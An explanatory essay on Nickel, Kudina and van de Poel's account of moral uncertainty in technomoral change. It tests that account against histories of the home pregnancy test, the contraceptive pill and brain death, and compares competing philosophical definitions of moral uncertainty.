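# Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change: the account of Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel

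## What did earlier theories of technology and moral change leave unexplained?

Technomoral change is the process in which technology and moral values, principles and judgments change one another. Some new technologies disrupt a society's morals and set off years of argument, while others change them almost unnoticed. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) explain this difference by arguing that disruptive technologies leave people unsure which values apply to their situation, or how to apply them, so that people have to search for a new way to make sense of what they are doing.

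*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* was published in Perspectives on Science on 2 April 2022 (volume 30, issue 2, pages 260–283). Philip Nickel was at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Olya Kudina and Ibo van de Poel were at Delft. The paper belongs to a special issue on "severe uncertainty" in science, medicine and technology. In *Introduction*, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) use that phrase for situations where people lack an adequate model or a probability distribution, do not know which theory of rational choice or knowledge is correct, or cannot see clearly what is ethically at stake. The other papers in the issue cover topics such as urban planning, autonomous robots and climate models.

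Nickel and colleagues describe moral change at three levels. The most general level consists of values, such as privacy or reproductive autonomy. The next consists of mid-level principles, such as a right of access to contraception. The last consists of particular judgments, such as a woman's decision to start taking the contraceptive pill or a neighbour's decision not to disapprove of somebody who has sex outside marriage. When the pill helped autonomy and privacy to displace chastity and fidelity in public talk about sex, this change in values led to changes in principles and in many private decisions.

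Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink set out a similar hierarchy for the older theory in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change*, a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009). They put abstract principles such as autonomy at the top, versions of those principles for a particular practice in the middle (patients must give informed consent), and concrete questions at the bottom (should a doctor ask a ten-year-old for consent?). They expect the abstract principles to change most slowly. On their reading, Western women could already appeal to the value of sexual autonomy before the pill, which gave them the means to practise it.

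### From routine to debate and back

Nickel and colleagues set out to correct a theory called NEST ("new and emerging science and technology") ethics. Swierstra and colleagues used the label for a catalogue of the stock arguments people make about such technologies, while Nickel and colleagues use it for the whole theory around the catalogue. The theory was meant to help people look ahead. Policymakers and citizens would read scenarios about a future technology and debate it together with the moral changes it might bring.

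The starting point is the American pragmatist John Dewey's view that people are primarily active and begin to reflect only when a practical problem stops them. On this view, morality consists mostly of moral routines, habits that people follow without reflection until something disturbs them. In an example that Swierstra and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a normal person with an obnoxious colleague does not decide that killing him would be wrong, because the thought never comes up.

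People notice a routine when somebody breaks it, when it conflicts with another routine, or when it gives no satisfactory answer to a new problem. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, describes several ways technology can cause this. It can reveal consequences, as when X-rays and computer statistics showed that smoking is harmful and offering a guest a cigarette stopped being good manners. It can also create new options, and so new duties, just as learning to swim may give someone an obligation to rescue a drowning stranger that a non-swimmer doesn't have. And it can remove the penalty that kept a norm in force, which is how Swierstra explains the pill's effect on the norm of female chastity.

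At this point "cold" morality turns into "hot" ethics, and people begin to argue openly about consequences, rights, fair distribution and what makes a life good. They may end the argument by adapting the technology to their morals, their morals to the technology, or each to the other, and the result then cools into a new routine. Swierstra says explicitly that the debate may also fail to produce answers that settle into routine.

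Swierstra and colleagues apply the sequence to a hypothetical pill that lets people eat all they want without gaining weight. They start from two Dutch ways of talking about obesity. Some people blame a weak will, while others blame unhealthy surroundings and want the state to change them. Moralists complain that the pill lets people buy a healthy body instead of earning it, and the policy-minded complain that it draws attention away from the surroundings. In the ending the chapter sketches, doctors first prescribe the drug to the pathologically obese. The distinction between patients and people with bad habits then fades, the drug becomes a lifestyle product, and self-control at the table comes to seem old-fashioned.

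### Three worries about routines

Nickel and colleagues accept much of this, but they argue that it does not explain why some changes of routine lead to heated debate and others do not. They raise three worries to support this objection.

One problem is that routines can change without disruption. Suppose that one year nobody can get the pill and everyone urges chastity and faithfulness, and that the next year the pill is available and people celebrate reproductive autonomy. People simply adjust, as they would after moving from the country to the city. Breaking old habits takes some effort, but there is no intense discussion. The old and new routines are incompatible, yet the change goes smoothly, so disruption cannot consist only in a change of routines.

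This seems the strongest of the three worries, even though it rests on an invented case. A defender of NEST ethics can fairly reply that the theory is about routines that technology disturbs, and that nothing disturbed anybody in the imagined world. But that world appears to contain every trigger on the list: people break the old rule, the old rule conflicts with the new one, and the old rule gives little guidance to a woman deciding whether to take the pill. If all of that can happen without heated debate, the list does not pick out the cases that become heated, and "disturbance" only renames what needed explaining.

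Nickel and colleagues also raise the converse problem, that disruption can occur while everyone's routines stay the same. They mention a quantum computer and a chip that would let parents select their children's characteristics. If such a device became possible, the prospect alone might unsettle people before anyone had used it, perhaps so much that they cling more fiercely to their existing values, with unexpected effects elsewhere.

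This observation is plausible, but it is weaker as an objection to the earlier work, because Swierstra and colleagues built their main case around a drug that nobody has taken. They assume that argument begins with the developers' first promises, and they cite human reproductive cloning, where in their view the principle of doing no harm blocked the experiments. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge Swierstra's remark that a debate may produce no new routine. They answer that the remark covers two very different outcomes, a stubborn return to the old routine and a lasting impasse, and that a theory should distinguish them. This distinction is useful, and NEST ethics could easily include it.

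The remaining worry is that moral change is often more fragmented than a move from one routine to another. The example is Google Glass, an augmented-reality device worn like glasses. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of the device to see how people gave new meanings to the value of privacy. The new practices around Glass did not fit the dominant definition of privacy as control over information. Other conceptions developed alongside it, with different implications for memory, being in public, communication and personal identity. According to Nickel and colleagues, parallel moral communities of this kind become disruptive when people need common norms, for regulation or to settle a conflict, and cannot readily find any. Society as a whole never moves from one routine to another in such a case, so that move cannot be the cause of the disruption.

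The Google Glass case works well against the bare sequence of routine, debate and new routine, but less well against Swierstra's fuller account. Swierstra describes morality as a force field in which conflicting norms compete. He points out that more than forty years after the pill arrived, some Dutch citizens still lived by the sexual morals of the 1950s, while others had been libertarians before it came. The 2009 chapter also calls a complete end to its imagined controversy unlikely. The Google Glass case adds that a single value can acquire several meanings at once, and it suggests when this becomes a problem. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, make a related complaint, that work on technomoral change gives too little attention to how values change. Kudina is an author of all three papers, though, so these criticisms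 are not independent.

Swierstra had already written in 2013 that modern societies live with "endemic moral uncertainty", and that people who are uncertain which norms and values apply find it hard to establish trust with each other. But that article treats uncertainty as a result of rapid technological change. Nickel and colleagues want to use it to explain what distinguishes disruptive changes from other changes.

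### Norm evolution and moral revolutions

Two other bodies of research seemed able to fill the gap. One concerns how norms evolve, such as those about smoking in public. As Nickel and colleagues read this literature, it explains norms through incentives: an "invisible hand" selects the rules that serve people best, or well enough, and when the incentives change, the norm changes. Disruption is then a switch from one way of doing things to another. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be confused, so it fits an imaginary world where everyone adapts smoothly to the pill but is a poor guide to the real one. Nickel and colleagues give this large field only one paragraph, and their criticism identifies a difference of interest more than a mistake.

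Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel find research on moral revolutions more useful. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that appeals to reason and morality rarely overturn a tradition, such as foot-binding in China, until the tradition begins to conflict with people's sense of honour. Nickel and colleagues consider treating a threat to honour as a signal that people need a new moral framework, but note that, as Appiah admits, honour has largely disappeared from public discourse.

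Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel focus mostly on Robert Baker's book *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019). Philosophical Disquisitions' *Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020) lists some of Baker's examples. People once thought it immoral to dissect a corpse, to be actively homosexual, or for a gentleman not to defend his honour in a duel, but most people in Western societies now think otherwise. Baker separates three kinds of change. In a moral revolution, people replace their moral paradigm, the framework they use to make moral judgments. In moral reform, reformers deliberately make changes within the existing paradigm. Moral drift happens without reformers. Nickel and colleagues value this scheme because it distinguishes disruptive moral change from moral change in general, a distinction NEST ethics lacks.

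Nickel and colleagues disagree with Baker about what drives a moral revolution. Baker defines it by the dissidents who set out to modify or displace the existing morality. In one of Baker's cases, women in nineteenth-century Britain demanded access to public latrines, against Victorian norms of femininity. Nickel and colleagues object that treating the women's advocacy groups as essential pushes economic conditions and the flushing toilet itself into the background. But the case also gives Baker some support, because although the toilet may have made public lavatories practical, somebody still had to demand that women be allowed to use them.

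Nickel and colleagues also object that Baker explains revolutions by social conflict and says little about perplexity. They turn to Baker's own model, Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), in which, as they read it, dissidents hardly figure. Kuhn concentrates on discoveries and persistently unsolved problems. He says that a new theory generally follows a period of "pronounced professional insecurity", which arises because scientists keep failing to solve the ordinary puzzles.

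Nickel and colleagues extend that insecurity to morality. In their account, technology and economic conditions put people in difficult situations where they have to improvise with the moral ideas they already have. The philosopher Julia Hermann had moved partly in this direction in 2019, with an account of moral progress that relies less on dissidents and more on knowledge than Baker's does, but she was writing about progress rather than disruption.

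### The working definitions

In their 2022 paper, Nickel and colleagues use "moral uncertainty" to mean being unsure, confused or perplexed about which values and norms apply, or how to apply them. They attribute it first to individuals, and call a group morally uncertain when its members are, separately or together. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. Andreoletti and colleagues give the standard definition as uncertainty about what one morally ought to do all things considered. For Ted Lockhart, it arises when moral theories recommend different actions and nobody knows which theory is correct. Nickel and colleagues also count doubts about how to describe the situation, and about whether blame, guilt or trust would be a fitting response to it.

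Such doubts can have several sources. Sometimes people have the moral concepts they need but do not know which one fits. Sometimes there is a hermeneutical gap, meaning that people lack a shared concept for understanding and explaining their experience. This idea is close to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker has called hermeneutical injustice. In other cases, the meaning of a thick concept shifts. A thick concept both describes something and carries moral weight. The paper's examples are "dead" and "pregnant". Calling a patient dead reports a bodily condition and also changes what others may do to the body. When a machine makes it unclear whether the word applies, it therefore creates both factual and moral doubt.

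Moral inquiry, a term that goes back to Dewey, is the search for values and concepts that would resolve moral uncertainty. A single person can begin it, but it is typically collective, since it aims to establish or restore consensus in the community. Nickel and colleagues allow that inquiry can be antagonistic, as long as the participants share a conversation in which they could still agree. This distinguishes it from mere controversy, in which people argue from fixed positions that are not open to shared resolution.

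In the example of the imaginary obesity pill, a doctor is inquiring if they ask colleagues whether an overweight but healthy man counts as a patient, and would act differently if given a good answer. A campaigner is not inquiring if they have already decided that the pill is cheating and repeat this in the newspaper every week. Historians may find this distinction harder to draw than philosophers do, because a letter to an editor records the writer's position but rarely shows whether the writer could still have changed it.

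## What do the pregnancy test, the pill and brain death show?

Nickel and colleagues develop their own account from the histories of the home pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. They draw on published histories, articles and letters from the time, and people's recollections. In each case they ask who was uncertain, about what, and when the uncertainty began and ended relative to the spread of the technology. They look for individuals' uncertainty in interviews, oral histories and reported conversations, and for uncertainty in society as a whole in newspapers and professional journals, where people took tentative positions and contradicted one another.

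Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel chose these cases because sources were available and because writers on technomoral change had already discussed them. They add that people have called each one a revolution, even though none of the three attracted much public attention at first. By themselves, these histories cannot show why some technologies disrupt morals and others do not. That would require comparing them with quiet changes, which may turn out to have left puzzled letters and awkward memories behind too.

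A paired case would have helped. Home blood-glucose meters, for example, moved a test from the clinic into the home at around the same time as the pregnancy test, and a historian could check whether patients and doctors were less uncertain about them. Nickel and colleagues admit that their cases lie in a "narrow band" of history and subject matter. All three are medical, and most of the evidence is American.

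### The home pregnancy test

The home test reached American women in the late 1970s. Nickel and colleagues say that until then, a woman who wanted medical confirmation had a doctor carry out a blood test. This is misleading, since laboratories had been testing urine for pregnancy since the late 1920s. But the argument depends instead on the fact that a woman no longer needed a doctor to perform the test or interpret the result.

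On their reading, the kit made parents and doctors renegotiate who had the authority to say that a woman was pregnant. Doctors at first opposed it because they feared that women would perform or read the test wrongly. The early kits were complicated, so this fear had some basis. In a 1976 letter to the American Journal of Public Health, P. A. Entwistle called the kits potentially dangerous and asked for legislation to limit their use, warning that the reputations of the companies and of laboratory technology would otherwise suffer. Entwistle does not sound uncertain, so by the paper's distinction between inquiry and controversy, the letter looks more like controversy.

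The personal testimony has a different problem, because none of the users says that they did not know which values applied. The testimony comes from early users' experiences collected by the US National Institutes of Health. One man recalls that his wife handed him a test wrapped in a bow, and that he sniffed it because he had no idea what it was. Another user liked knowing before the doctor did. A third says the test reduced her anxiety at not knowing, whether or not she wanted to be pregnant. These people were surprised or relieved, and the third user's doubt was about a fact, whether she was pregnant, which the test settled.

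Most respondents took the pregnancy test alone, made a decision about the pregnancy, and only then chose whether to tell anyone. One woman who had an abortion was grateful that she could find out privately and still have options. She may have agonised over the decision, but the passage Nickel and colleagues quote is about privacy and choice.

Buying the kit was less private than using it. The historian Sarah Leavitt found that health officials, advice books and women's magazines linked users with promiscuity and pregnancy outside marriage, and many women travelled to another town to avoid being recognised at the shop. Over time, as the movement for reproductive rights succeeded, people came to praise such women for taking charge of their own bodies. This is good evidence of moral change. The stigma is poor evidence of uncertainty, though, because people who stigmatise others usually apply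 the old norm with complete confidence. The recollection that Nickel and colleagues quote here doesn't quite fit either, because it comes from a woman who went past protesters to an abortion clinic for a test to avoid her own doctor, and a home kit might have spared her the trip.

The case still shows that the concept of pregnancy shifted, from something a doctor diagnosed in a patient to something a woman could discover for herself, so that a couple could take on parental responsibilities earlier. But the evidence does not show people struggling with that shift.

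### The pill

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. In this case, Nickel and colleagues find people who really were asking what they should do. They cite George Cvetkovich and colleagues, who wrote in a 1975 article that the possibility of taking the pill often troubled American adolescents because it made them ask what they thought of casual sex. At a public university in California in the late 1960s, students and staff discussed whether it was right for the campus health service to provide contraception. The university discussion is probably the best evidence in this case, since the health service had to adopt some policy and the people discussing it had apparently not made up their minds.

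Other evidence is harder to connect to the pill. In 1965 Dana Farnsworth described "confusion" among students and parents, but it concerned proper sexual behaviour in general. Nickel and colleagues note that the phrase "sexual revolution" goes back to the 1920s. Some of the confusion might well have arisen without the pill.

Doctors had their own dispute about the pill, even when it was for married women. Some prescribed it as soon as they could. Others argued publicly that it was not a medical treatment, because people took it for social reasons, and the British Medical Journal printed a long series of letters about this. The argument was partly about whether family planning clinics or ordinary doctors should be in charge. It resembles the debate that Swierstra and colleagues imagined over the obesity pill, where doctors no longer know whether the person in front of them is a patient. "Medical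 treatment" seems to be a thick concept here, since calling something a treatment also helps to justify a doctor in providing it.

Many Catholics became more accepting of contraception during the 1960s, while others, especially those with more authority in the Church, continued to oppose it even for married couples. Many country music stations refused to play Loretta Lynn's song "The Pill" as late as 1975, although it still became a hit. Both are examples of disagreement, but a bishop who opposes contraception and a couple who use it may each be quite sure of their views. Evidence of inquiry would have to come from Catholics who were still deciding.

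Black women faced distinct questions, which Nickel and colleagues later treat as part of "differential disruption". Many distrusted birth control programmes because of the memory of white control over Black sexuality under slavery and of coercion in clinics. The promoters' ties to the eugenics movement gave further grounds for suspicion. Black women who wanted to control their own fertility also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. Such well-founded distrust is not itself moral uncertainty, but a woman who had to get the pill from people she distrusted, against the wishes of leaders in her own community, faced a hard choice, and the usual public debate about chastity would have helped her little with it.

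### Brain death and the ventilator

Brain death fits the account best. Doctors explicitly asked whether certain patients were alive, and what they could do to those patients depended on the answer. De Georgia (2014), in *History of brain death as death*, dates positive-pressure ventilation to 1950 and the first mass-produced ventilator to 1955. A ventilator pumps air into the lungs, so the heart can keep beating in someone whose brain no longer works. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Nickel quotes Robert Baker on why this was a moral problem. Doctors had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick, which they understood as a duty to preserve life, but neither they nor the families now knew how to treat these patients.

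Nickel and colleagues identify three sources of uncertainty: whether to keep ventilating such a patient, what it meant if the brain showed no electrical activity, and whether surgeons could take the patient's organs. In 2020 Nickel had distinguished only two, the status of the patient and the use of the body as a resource. The longer list is more useful to a historian because different doctors often worked on these problems for different reasons.

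Doctors met the problem of continued ventilation at the bedside. Nickel and colleagues quote the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who described comatose patients in 1955 and said that "we had no language to describe them". This is close to a textbook hermeneutical gap, although Fisher was complaining about how to examine and rate patients. The moral side is clearer in a French example that the 2022 paper does not use. In 1959 Mollaret and Goulon described a condition they called *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma". All their patients died of cardiac arrest within days. Even so, De Georgia reports that they hesitated to call the condition death and asked whether doctors had the right to stop treatment based on criteria that purported to mark where life ended.

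Doctors also asked the Catholic Church for guidance. Bruno Haid, the head of anaesthesia at the university surgical clinic in Innsbruck, put three moral questions about resuscitation to Pope Pius XII, who discussed them in *Discurso del Santo Padre Pío XII sobre tres cuestiones de moral médica* (1957), an address to doctors on 24 November. Pius left the definition of death to doctors. But he did say, as a Harvard committee later summarised in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), that doctors must use ordinary means to restore a patient but need not continue extraordinary means indefinitely in a hopeless case. Nickel and colleagues are therefore only half right when they write that the Pope raised the question of how to deal with comatose patients but declined to answer it.

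This matters for the paper's evidence of public confusion, which is that two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the Pope's statement. One reported that doctors were entitled to try every means of saving a patient, even one whose heart had stopped, and the other that they could withdraw artificial methods in such a case. Nickel and colleagues consider whether both could be true, and reply that the Pope can hardly have meant that. But on the committee's summary, he seems to have meant something very close to it, namely that a doctor may continue but at some point no longer has to. The newspapers may have reported different parts of the same position. They are therefore weak evidence that the public was at a loss, though Haid's questions remain good evidence that doctors were.

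### What a flat EEG meant

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity, and it is flat when the machine detects none. Doctors had to decide whether a flat EEG meant that the patient was dead, that the patient would soon die, or that the machine had missed some activity.

Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, recorded the EEG of a patient in an emergency ward in 1941. Nickel and colleagues say Schwab concluded that the "electrocardiogram" was a better indicator of the time of death than the heartbeat. An electrocardiogram records the heart, so this is probably a slip for "electroencephalogram". The sentence could be true as written, since a machine may detect heart activity that a doctor cannot hear, but it would then have little to do with the brain. Schwab's later work certainly concerned the EEG. De Georgia reports that in 1954 Schwab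 examined a patient with a massive brain haemorrhage who had no reflexes, breathing or EEG activity. Schwab and his colleagues decided that the patient was dead, although the heart was still beating, and turned off the respirator. In 1963 Schwab proposed these signs as general criteria for death, and in 1968 he reported on 90 patients who met them, none of whom had survived.

Others trusted the EEG much less. MacDonald (2016), in *Crossing the Rubicon*, describes a meeting of the World Medical Association in Sydney in August 1968, where delegates argued about how anyone could know that a patient's condition was irreversible. The association's chairman cited a patient who recovered after four days without recorded brain activity. Delegates also discussed research in Edinburgh, where four out of five patients judged dead by EEG later recovered. MacDonald points out that these patients had been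 poisoned and that barbiturates would have affected their brainwaves. The doubt was mostly about facts, but it had an obvious moral side, because a patient could not recover once a surgeon had removed their organs.

### Organs

A kidney is in better condition if blood circulates through it until the surgeon removes it, and a heart or liver needs this even more. Surgeons therefore had an interest in donors whose hearts were still beating on a ventilator. MacDonald shows that concern about this began with kidneys. People often date it later, to the first successful human heart transplant, which Christiaan Barnard performed in Cape Town in December 1967. But in 1964 the British kidney surgeon Michael Woodruff had already written that knowing somebody was waiting for a kidney would inevitably have some influence on doctors' decision about the donor's death. In the same year James Hardy could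 not carry out a planned human heart transplant in the United States because nobody on his team would stop the potential donor's respirator.

At Woodruff's urging, the Ciba Foundation, which promoted international medical research, held a symposium on the ethics of transplantation in London in 1966. Ross and Thistlethwaite (2016), in *The 1966 Ciba Symposium on Transplantation Ethics*, date it to March, though De Georgia puts it in November. Doctors, judges, legal scholars, a minister and a science journalist attended. The surgeon Guy Alexandre presented five criteria that he had already used to declare donors dead: wide pupils in both eyes, no reflexes, no spontaneous breathing, falling blood pressure and a flat EEG. Some participants applauded him, while others thought the practice ethically suspect. According to Nickel and colleagues, the participants could not agree on whether to redefine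 death or what its signs should be, and some warned against redefining it only to make transplants easier.

This looks like moral inquiry in the paper's sense, but not everyone took part in it. Kinnaert argues that the surgeons who first took kidneys from patients with beating hearts did not know they were changing the definition of death. They regarded death as a biological phenomenon, and brain death as simply a new form of it produced by intensive care. If this is right, some of the people closest to the technology were not uncertain about the concept, even while Woodruff, a surgeon in the same field, worried about how doctors would apply it.

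MacDonald's history also qualifies the remark that the three cases got little public attention at first. That may be true of the neurologists' discussions in the 1950s, but by the mid-1960s newspapers were following transplant surgery closely. In April 1966 the Daily Mail was asking when it was morally right to remove an organ from the newly dead.

### The Harvard committee

In September 1967 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital, asked the dean of Harvard Medical School to call a meeting about the "hopelessly unconscious patient". This led to a thirteen-member committee that included Schwab, the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, appeared on 5 August 1968. Under its criteria, the patient had to be completely unresponsive, with no movement, spontaneous breathing or reflexes.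 A flat EEG was only "confirmatory", for use when a machine was available. Doctors had to repeat the tests after at least 24 hours and rule out low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates.

The report also told doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on a person who was still alive under the law at the time. This supports Nickel and colleagues' claim that factual and moral uncertainty were connected here, because the same act could be either ending a life or disconnecting a corpse, depending on whether the doctor had already declared the patient dead.

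The committee's drafts show perhaps the clearest uncertainty of the three cases. De Georgia writes that Schwab, who had pronounced a patient dead on such grounds in 1954, now urged Beecher not to redefine death and to concentrate on irreversible coma. Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy and wrote "death". Beecher wavered between calling the condition a coma in which doctors could stop treatment, after which the patient would die, and calling it death, even though the heart was still beating. The published version kept both ideas, with "irreversible coma" in the title and "brain death" in the committee's name.

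The opening paragraph of the committee's report gives two reasons for a new definition, and the second is that obsolete criteria can lead to controversy in obtaining organs. This contradicts the 2022 paper, in which Nickel and colleagues say that the committee was careful to avoid any suggestion that concerns about transplants had motivated its criteria. The committee did try to avoid a conflict of interest in individual cases, by advising that the doctors who declared a death should have no part in a later transplant.

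Historians disagree about how much this motive mattered. In *A change of heart and a change of mind*, Giacomini (1997) studied the committee's files and concluded that transplant interests, perhaps more in kidneys than in hearts, had a particularly strong influence on the final criteria. Gary Belkin argues that Beecher mainly cared about what intensive care was doing to patients with severe brain damage. De Georgia also thinks transplantation was not a principal cause, and notes that Schwab and others had begun their work in the early 1950s. But Murray and Beecher both wrote of patients "stacked up" in hospitals waiting for organs, which makes it hard to treat transplantation as a minor concern.

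Nickel and colleagues do not need to win this argument, because a surgeon can want a kidney and still not know whether the donor is dead. Giacomini found that medical researchers disputed and negotiated the features of brain death throughout the 1960s. This finding even helps Nickel and colleagues, since it suggests that neither the ventilator nor the EEG determined the answer. But it counts against the claim that people were only trying to resolve their perplexity, because some of them also wanted a particular answer.

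A practical answer came sooner than a philosophical one. Clinton (2025) recounts in *Defining Death Anew* that Beecher separated the criteria for death, which he considered technical, from its definition, which he left to philosophy and theology. In 1970, two years after his committee's report, he said that only "a very bold man" would attempt to define death.

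## How does moral uncertainty make a change disruptive?

Beecher could leave the definition of death to philosophers, but a doctor with a patient on a ventilator had to act that day. Nickel and colleagues build their account around people in this position. The account has a fairly clear order, though they do not number the steps. A technology puts someone in a situation that their moral habits do not cover. The person doubts how to interpret the situation, and so doubts what they and others may do. This doubt is distressing, so the person looks for an answer, usually with others. Either the group accepts an answer, which can become a new routine, or the search fails.

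The distress of moral uncertainty matters because it prompts inquiry. Nickel and colleagues take this idea from the pragmatists Dewey and Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce wrote that the irritation of doubt is the only immediate motive for the struggle to reach a belief, and he called that struggle "inquiry".

Inquirers do not know in advance what will work, but they can reinterpret rules that worked before, reason about the new dilemma, or use their moral imagination. When Pius XII told doctors that they need not continue extraordinary means in a hopeless case, he applied an existing distinction to a new machine. Sometimes no existing concept is adequate and people have to invent one, such as "brain death".

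Nickel and colleagues call technomoral change disruptive because it is "personal, hazardous, and resource-intensive". It is personal because the people who might use the technology have a stake in how the moral uncertainty is resolved. It is hazardous because someone who proposes a new way of seeing the situation may fail to persuade the others in the discussion, or may persuade them but find that the wider public does not understand or approve. The surgeon Guy Alexandre took this risk when he told the 1966 symposium about the criteria he already used to declare donors dead. If his colleagues had rejected them, they would have concluded that he was taking organs from living patients. It is resource-intensive because people need imagination to find a new interpretation, effort to explain it, and others who are willing to listen.

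A campaigner with fixed views may also have a personal stake, take risks and spend a lot of effort, so uncertainty, rather than these features, must distinguish disruption from ordinary controversy. But Nickel and colleagues define moral disruption as the attempt to close a gap in interpretation and concepts, and they call the distress its "phenomenological core". This definition makes uncertainty almost part of disruption, so it can hardly also be a separate cause. Historical evidence could instead be used to test whether uncertainty explains something else, such as why a debate lasts for years or why a society's norms end up different.

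### One patient under three definitions

Suppose a doctor in 1960 has a patient with no reflexes and a flat EEG, whose heart is beating because of a ventilator. The doctor does not know whether to turn the ventilator off.

Lockhart's definition covers the doctor only if the doctor is unsure which moral theory is correct. The doctor might be torn between utilitarianism, which could favour using the machine for somebody else, and a theory that forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefit. But these theories conflict only if the patient is alive. If the patient is dead, turning off the machine kills nobody, and both theories allow it. A doctor who was sure of the theory against killing would still not know whether to turn off the machine. Nickel and colleagues observe that nobody in their three cases referred to moral theories and that doctors instead went back and forth between ways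 of understanding death, which is a convincing reason not to use Lockhart's definition here.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist (2017) defines moral uncertainty more broadly, as doubt about what one ought to do that remains once the empirical facts are fixed. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts but may still not know whether she is obliged to donate the money. Bykvist's definition would also cover the doctor's uncertainty if the doctor knew that the patient had taken no barbiturates, that the brain would never recover, and that the heart would stop within days, but still did not know whether turning off the ventilator was permissible.

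Nickel and colleagues reply that the facts and the morals are hard to separate here, because "dead" is a thick concept. This is a problem for Bykvist only if "the patient is dead" is one of the facts to hold fixed. In that case, stipulating the fact removes the doctor's doubt, and the definition misses what troubled people. But a defender of Bykvist can hold fixed only the state of the brain and heart, and leave open whether to call that state death. The doubt then remains, and the definition covers it.

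Bykvist's definition leaves out doubts that are not about what to do. The patient's family may not know whether it is time to grieve, or whether to trust or blame a doctor who turns off the machine. Nickel and colleagues count these doubts as moral uncertainty too, so their definition better describes what people at the bedside went through. But it also makes ordinary factual doubt harder to exclude. A doctor who wonders whether barbiturates have flattened the EEG needs a blood test, and this doubt should count as moral only if it also makes the doctor unsure how to treat the patient.

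Philosophers who use the narrower definitions often want a rule for acting under uncertainty. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* recommends hedging where possible. A diner who is unsure whether eating meat is wrong should order the vegetables, which are permissible on either view. Hedging does not help the doctor if keeping a hopeless patient on a ventilator might also be wrong. In such cases, the essay recommends weighing how likely each view is to be true against how much is at stake if it is. A doctor might therefore have to leave the machine on even if she thinks there is only a small chance that turning it off is killing.

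In 2020 Nickel considered a more permissive rule for the same choice: if each option might be permissible and might be wrong, the doctor may choose either. The two rules can give different answers, which illustrates Nickel's reply that philosophers have proposed contradictory rules, and that these rules are less certain than the moral questions they are meant to settle. A doctor who relied on one might also find that nobody else accepted the reasoning.

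### Feelings, reasons and harm

In the same article, Nickel argued that a person is uncertain when they have too little reason to close a question, and that their feeling of uncertainty is "grounded" when it responds to this lack of reasons. A relative who fully accepts that a patient is dead but cannot bear to see the ventilator turned off is distressed but not uncertain in this sense.

The 2022 paper's emphasis on distress makes it easier to confuse distress with a lack of reasons. But the paper is compatible with Nickel's 2020 paper, which also limited moral disruption to people who actually feel uncertain, and their communities. The lack of reasons determines which distress is relevant, and the distress explains why people begin to inquire. If Kinnaert is right about the surgeons who considered brain death a plain biological fact, they felt no doubt and had no motive to inquire, however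 weak their reasons were. A historian therefore needs evidence both that people were troubled and that they lacked an answer. Letters and memories usually show the distress more clearly.

Nickel's main question in 2020 was whether moral uncertainty harms people. On what he calls the Harm Account, it always does. People who do not know their own obligations cannot properly exercise moral agency, and people who do not know others' obligations cannot tell what to expect of them or when to hold them responsible. In the ventilator case, doctors did not know what they were permitted to do, and families did not know what standard to use when deciding whether to trust the doctors. The harm is this setback to their interests as moral agents, and the unpleasant feeling of uncertainty is a response to that setback.

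Nickel raises two problems for the view that moral uncertainty harms people. Most people now think it was right to abandon the rule against ever withdrawing life support, so it seems odd to say that people were worse off when they began to doubt the rule. It is also strange to call a careful doctor's uncertainty a harm, since it may show good moral judgment.

The Qualified Harm Account therefore makes exceptions for uncertainty that belongs to moral progress and for uncertainty that expresses virtuous deliberation. Under the exception for progress, uncertainty may be harmful at first and stop being harmful once it is settled that the technology is for the best, even if people remain just as uncertain. Nickel admits that this is strange, and adds that a technology can develop in many ways, so its eventual benefits may not be settled when it first appears.

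The exception for virtue has limits too. Nickel compares a doctor who thinks carefully about withdrawing ventilation in 1975 with the family of a teenager hurt in a motorcycle accident, who are forced to think about it. The doctor does not seem to be harmed. The family may deliberate as well as the doctor, but this does not cancel the harm, just as forcing somebody into deadly danger is no less harmful when they respond with courage.

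The family also seems to be a counterexample to the exception for progress. If ventilation was already clearly for the best by 1975, the exception implies that the family's uncertainty did them no harm. But the lives that ventilators and transplants saved elsewhere do not seem to have made this family's position any better.

Nickel does not choose between the accounts and argues that they often lead to similar advice. His present-day example is the mass collection of health data, where people do not know whether they ought to share their records or may refuse. Nobody yet knows whether looser norms would be for the best, so on either account there is at least a risk of harm, and a reason to prevent, reduce or compensate for it. The 2022 account does not depend on which of the two is right, since uncertainty can move people to inquire even if it does not harm them.

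### Who is uncertain, and when

Nickel and colleagues use the term "differential disruption" for the way one technology raises different moral questions for different people. These questions depend on which institutions control the technology, how much expertise it requires and how different groups receive it. A woman could ask for the pill, but there is no evidence that patients were in a position to ask for a ventilator. The uncertainty begins with users and possible users, including professionals. Doctors often wanted to settle who had the authority to decide and what the policy should be, while women and couples had to decide what they themselves would do. Nickel and colleagues find that people further from the technology take political positions instead of trying to answer a question, and that a few main issues replace the varied problems of individual users.

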